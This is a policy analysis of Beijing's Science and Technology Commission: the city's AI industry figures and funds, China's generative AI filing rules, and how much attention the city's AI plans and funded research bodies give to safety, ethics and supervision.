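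The number of core AI companies is a weaker measure than it looks, because officials have probably changed how they count them. Beijing had 1,048 in October 2022, 29% of China's total, as Yang (2023) reported in *Large models benchmarking ChatGPT to be built*. By 2025 it had more than 2,500, about half the national total, according to Wang. These figures imply that there were roughly 2,500 companies outside Beijing in both years, but the rest of China is unlikely to have gained almost none during an AI boom.

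Beijing had 241 filed models by the end of 2025 and 259 by July 2026. A filed model has completed the registration required of public generative AI services. The totals do not measure the models' quality or how many people use them. They also do not show whether the city reached its AI+ target of 100 "excellent" industry models, because they include general-purpose models and models that run on phones.

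Usage figures are more informative, but they reflect the growth of one company, Beijing-based ByteDance. Its chatbot, Doubao, had over 382 million monthly users by mid-2026, up from 172 million in the third quarter of 2025, and was processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day. The economic development zone's new "token factory", a computing centre for running models, can produce 1.4 trillion a day, less than 1% as many. ByteDance could pay for most of this growth itself, so city subsidies probably made little difference.

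The city's AI fund had approved 64 investments worth 6.46 billion yuan by the end of April 2026, and paid out 4.61 billion. The average approval was about 100 million yuan, far more than the project grants the Commission offers. City officials say the fund brought in over 40 billion yuan of outside capital, almost nine yuan for each yuan it paid out. That figure probably overstates the fund's effect, since private investors might have backed many of the same companies anyway.

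Total investment in Beijing's AI companies also rose, from 28 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Youth Daily and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). But the city's share of the national total fell from over 40% to a little over 30%. If the two reports count investment in the same way, funding grew even faster elsewhere in China, and a national boom explains the increase better than Beijing's policies do.

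The policies may still have worked. The subsidies lowered costs for the companies that received them, and some may have trained models they could not otherwise have afforded. Finding out whether they did would require comparing similar companies with and without support. The economy bureau's minimum spending rules offer one way to do this, since companies that spent just under 20 million yuan are probably much like those that spent just over it. City officials have published totals rather than a comparison of this kind.

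The next target, a trillion yuan in two years, is more demanding. To reach it from 450 billion yuan, the core industry would have to grow by about 49% a year. In Haidian, which has most of the industry, it grew by 30% in 2025.

When city officials presented the agent measures in July 2026, they acknowledged that high-performance computing was still scarce and that models and the software around them needed better basic algorithms. They also said the city lacked the standards and services for using agents on a large scale. Beijing Release (北京发布), the city government's news account, published their remarks in *新政加持！北京智能体发展跑出“加速度”* (2026).

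Two of these problems resemble those in the Commission's 2023 draft. The list no longer includes a shortage of top researchers, which fits the city's large number of AI scholars, but dependence on foreign technology has proved much harder to end. The Commission had wanted Beijing to be largely self-sufficient in computing chips by 2025. In January 2026, the development and reform commission set a goal of reaching basic self-sufficiency in computing power in about two years.

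## What the Commission does about AI safety, ethics and supervision

The Commission has no power to approve a chatbot, suspend it or punish the company behind it for what the chatbot writes. Those powers come from national rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, available in English as Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads in applying them. The rules list eight kinds of department that should manage generative AI, including science and technology departments such as the Commission. Each must act within its existing legal authority, so the rules give the Commission no new power to compel anyone.

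### From security assessment to filing

The rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. They don't apply to a university or company that only develops a model or uses one internally. Services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", meaning the potential to sway opinion or organise people, also need a security assessment and a filing (备案). In practice, this category includes most public chatbots.

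A Beijing company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It assesses its service against the rules, which ban content that endangers national security or spreads false information. They also require lawful training data and steps to prevent discrimination.
2. It can take its papers to one of four "large-model service stations", where staff explain the rules and give the application a free first check.
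3. The CAC decides whether to approve the filing.
4. Once the service is running, the company must label generated images and videos, stop illegal output and report it. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. In serious cases they can suspend the service.

The city helps mostly at the second step, and its internet office, the CAC's local counterpart, leads this work. According to Beijing Release's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026), Li Degang, a deputy director of the office, said the stations had greatly reduced the time and cost of filing, but he gave no figures. The office also runs a lighter procedure called registration (登记), generally for products that use a model someone else has already filed. It plans to let the stations handle registrations, and to appraise the stations on the number and quality of the products they register. Counting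 registrations gives a station some reason to let weak products through, so the office's spot checks will be important.

Mentougou, a district in western Beijing, has had an "algorithm registration centre" since July 2024. Its staff advise companies on their filing papers and on intellectual property rather than regulating them. The local government, the state-owned Zhongguancun Development Group and Huawei founded the centre, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation*. The same partners also offer companies computing power based on Huawei's chips.

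Local governments also want to pay companies for filing. In October 2025 Beijing's sub-centre, the new administrative quarter in the east, proposed paying up to 1 million yuan to a company that files a generative AI service with the CAC and puts it to good use. Only the CAC can decide whether to accept the filing. The proposal is in the sub-centre's draft measures, *北京城市副中心关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*.

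The internet office also handles enforcement. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, it removed 92,800 pieces of illegal content and took down 2,337 accounts and 57 apps, Beijing Release reported.

### The safety clauses of 2023

Three of the 16 tasks in the 2023–2025 plan are about safety, covering trustworthy AI, supervision and ethics. The 21 measures for general AI include one on testing models and end with a chapter of four on supervision.

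The task on trustworthy AI suits the Commission best because it consists of research. The Commission's draft of the plan calls for studying stability, explainability, fairness and security. A stable system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile, and an explainable one lets people find out why it gave an answer. The draft also includes work on cryptography to protect sensitive data and a scheme for grading how trustworthy different kinds of AI are. Such grades could help buyers, since a hospital needs a more reliable system than a shop does.

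The measure on testing provides for benchmarks and tools. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found that the city wanted independent, non-profit third parties to create the benchmarks. Otherwise, developers can choose tests that favour their own models. But the measure is in the chapter on building large models, not the one on supervision, so officials probably cared about performance at least as much as safety.

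Heide also noticed that the city seemed keen on research into "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means getting a model to do what people actually want. The Beijing Municipal Government's English text of the measures doesn't mention it. The phrase most likely comes from the measure on algorithms, which covers training and reasoning methods. If so, officials may have seen alignment mainly as a way to improve the product, since a chatbot that understands what its users mean is more useful as well as safer. Their interest in alignment is fairly clear, but it is weak evidence that they worried about losing control of advanced AI.

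The supervision chapter has four parts:

- Measure 18 provides for trials of "inclusive and prudent supervision" (包容审慎监管), meaning light oversight that relies on guidance, in key areas of Zhongguancun.
- Measure 19 has officials keep in regular contact with developers and help them with security tests, assessments and filing.
- Measure 20 covers network security and personal data.
- Measure 21 covers ethics, through a public service platform and training.

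The Zhongguancun trial would take place in the science park that the Commission's other half manages, but the Commission could not have used it to excuse companies from filing. Its draft of the plan says that such supervision must follow existing policies and regulations, and neither document identifies a rule that officials would relax. Three months later, the national rules adopted the same phrase, which left less for a local trial to add.

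### Ethics under another name

The Chinese draft of the plan calls its last task 伦理治理 ("ethics governance") and refers repeatedly to science and technology ethics. The Beijing Municipal Government's English summary of the final plan and the English text of measure 21 instead use the phrase "principles and codes of conduct in scientific activities", which sounds more like a rule against faking data. Neither text contains the word "ethics". The second official summary of the plan does use the term "technology ethics", so the difference probably comes from translation rather than a change of policy.

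The most demanding part of the task is a second check on ethics reviews of high-risk projects. After an institution's ethics committee reviewed a project, a group of experts would re-examine its decision. This is a safeguard because the committee may depend on the institution whose work it judges. The draft does not define "high-risk", and it only promises to "explore" the arrangement, while both English summaries say the city will establish it. Either the final plan was firmer than the draft or the translators left out the qualification.

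### What the city carried out

The clearest result is help with filing, although the internet office provides it, not the Commission. The city has also opened its sandbox for AI training data, which lets officials supervise how a few organisations use data before setting rules for everyone.

The sandbox grew out of a data pilot zone that opened on 10 November 2023 and has a planned area of 68 square kilometres, according to China Daily's *Beijing builds data infrastructure pilot zone* (2023). In July 2024, the city launched a pilot of its public data training base, according to China Daily's *Achievements made in Beijing basic data systems pilot zone* (2024). In June 2026, Beijing Youth Daily described the base as the country's first and said Beijing had also led the way with the sandbox. The newspaper did not name any participants or report any results.

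The newspaper presented both as ways to improve the supply and circulation of data. The sandbox may well protect patients' records while companies train models on them, but it doesn't address what those models later do. The Commission's role is also doubtful. The economy and information technology bureau's 2025 rules for its dataset rewards name the base as one place to open the data, which suggests the bureau is more closely involved.

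Two newer steps came from other parts of the government. In March 2026 a data and AI security testing centre opened to support Mentougou's plans for a security pilot zone. It will test systems, assess risks and develop standards, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). In July, new rules on professional titles, *北京市人工智能专业职称评价办法*, made AI safety governance, which includes ethics review, one of four specialities in which AI engineers can gain a formal rank. This should help employers recruit reviewers, but it gives little indication of how many risky projects outside experts have re-examined.

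The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so readers can easily overestimate how much of the city's spending makes AI safer. Beijing Youth Daily says the Commission ran its September 2026 call with the city police and the examinations authority. The security gate and the camera-network model in that call use AI for security rather than making AI itself safer. The AI+ plan that the Commission co-issued in 2024 also covers surveillance and censorship, as CSET notes in the introduction to its translation.

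### Safety in the later plans

| Document | Room for safety |
|---|---|
| 2023–2025 plan (May 2023) | 3 of 16 tasks |
| 21 measures (May 2023) | 4 measures on supervision and 1 on testing models |
| AI innovation action plan (January 2026) | Last of 9 initiatives |
| AI for Science, 2026–2028 (mid-2026) | None of 5 main headings |
| AI agents (July 2026) | None of 4 headings, but a call to keep agents secure and controllable |
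| Digital Beijing plan for 2026–2030 (September 2026) | A passage on AI safety governance |

Safety gets less attention in the 2026 plans for the AI industry than it did in 2023. Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026) noted the January plan's strong emphasis on technological innovation. The targets Wang lists from the plan cover computing, data, applications, investment and the number of companies, including unicorns. None measures safety, for example by counting the dangerous faults that testers find before release.

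The July measures on agents address safety only briefly, which is more surprising because an agent can cause damage directly by acting on a user's behalf, unlike a chatbot that only produces text. Officials presenting the measures said safety governance faced new challenges, according to Beijing Release. The measures respond only at the end of a passage about helping agents work with different software, which asks developers to keep agents secure and controllable.

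The digital plan of September 2026 went further. The city government promised stronger safety management for AI agents, a "test range" for AI and a toolbox for simulating attacks and defences, Sina Finance (新浪财经) reported. The government also said it would keep reviewing the filing and security of large models used by government offices. The city therefore still addresses AI safety, but has moved some of it from its plans for promoting AI to a plan for running digital services. Counting headings is also a crude test, since one enforceable rule can matter more than many stated intentions.

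### Safety research with the city's backing

Beijing took an interest in AI ethics before the chatbot boom. When the city launched China's first AI pilot zone in February 2019, the zone's tasks included exploring ethical standards, TechNode reported. That May, BAAI issued the Beijing AI Principles, which cover how people should research, develop, use and govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission deserves some indirect credit because it had helped found BAAI six months earlier. But BAAI is a research institute and cannot make companies follow the principles.

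BAAI has since become one of the Chinese organisations that foreign safety researchers take most seriously. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for Chinese equivalents of other countries' government AI safety institutes. It put BAAI among the five most promising and found that BAAI did all three kinds of work such institutes do: technical research and testing, standards, and international cooperation. IAPS recommended BAAI for cooperation in particular. The US export restrictions of March 2025 do not forbid conversations about safety, but they have probably made American institutions more cautious about working with BAAI.

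The amount of public money going to BAAI's safety research is unknown, so the Commission's contribution could be anywhere from minor to substantial.

The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment has the more ambitious aim of "superalignment", which means keeping an AI system under human control when it is much more capable than the people supervising it. Researchers at the laboratory plan to combine supervision from outside a model with changes to how it works inside, and to test their methods on frontier models. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. The laboratory's team includes psychologists and brain scientists as well as computer scientists.

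The laboratory first appeared officially at the Zhongguancun Forum, as part of a new city network for AI safety governance. The Commission normally recognizes municipal key laboratories, so it most likely endorsed this one, but it is probably not the founder or main funder.

The laboratory's founding director, Yi Zeng, is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025). The institute works on long-term risks from AI and tries to connect researchers with industry and government. The Commission usually oversees new-type research institutes like this one, but the economy and information technology bureau supervises it, according to Liu Chao Lab. Beijing Youth Daily does not list it among the four new-type AI institutes that the city has supported since 2018. The Commission therefore seems to have had little to do with founding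 the institute, though it may fund some of its projects.

The institute's company partners include Zhongke Wenge, the proposed developer of the Commission's call-management system. Such partnerships can give safety researchers access to real products, but they also make it harder for the institute to judge the same companies independently.

### Promoting AI and making it safe

The Commission has incentives to put growth first. Its officials help set targets for the industry and publish the results. A safety test that delays a product makes those targets harder to meet, while nobody records the accidents it prevents. None of the ten AI projects on the Commission's November 2026 list was research into making AI safer. This is only one list, drawn from calls for practical applications, but it is consistent with the concern that a body whose job is to promote an industry will neglect its risks.

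Keeping the regulator separate from the promoter is sensible. If the Commission could also approve models, it would be judging companies whose success it reports as its own. The CAC has its own powers and does not need Beijing's companies to reach a trillion yuan. Meanwhile, the Commission can pay for research that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as superalignment.

This defence works fairly well for public chatbots, where the CAC and the city's internet office can remove a service. It is weaker for unreleased models, which the national rules on generative AI exempt. The extra duties depend on a service's influence over the public, not on whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network. A company would not have to file an unreleased model under these rules before using it, though other laws still apply if it uses the model to do harm.

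The Commission could narrow that gap without becoming a regulator. It already writes detailed conditions into its challenges, such as requiring software to run on two kinds of Chinese chip. It could likewise require developers who take its money to test for dangerous abilities and publish the results before they release a model. This requirement wouldn't apply to companies that pay for their own research.
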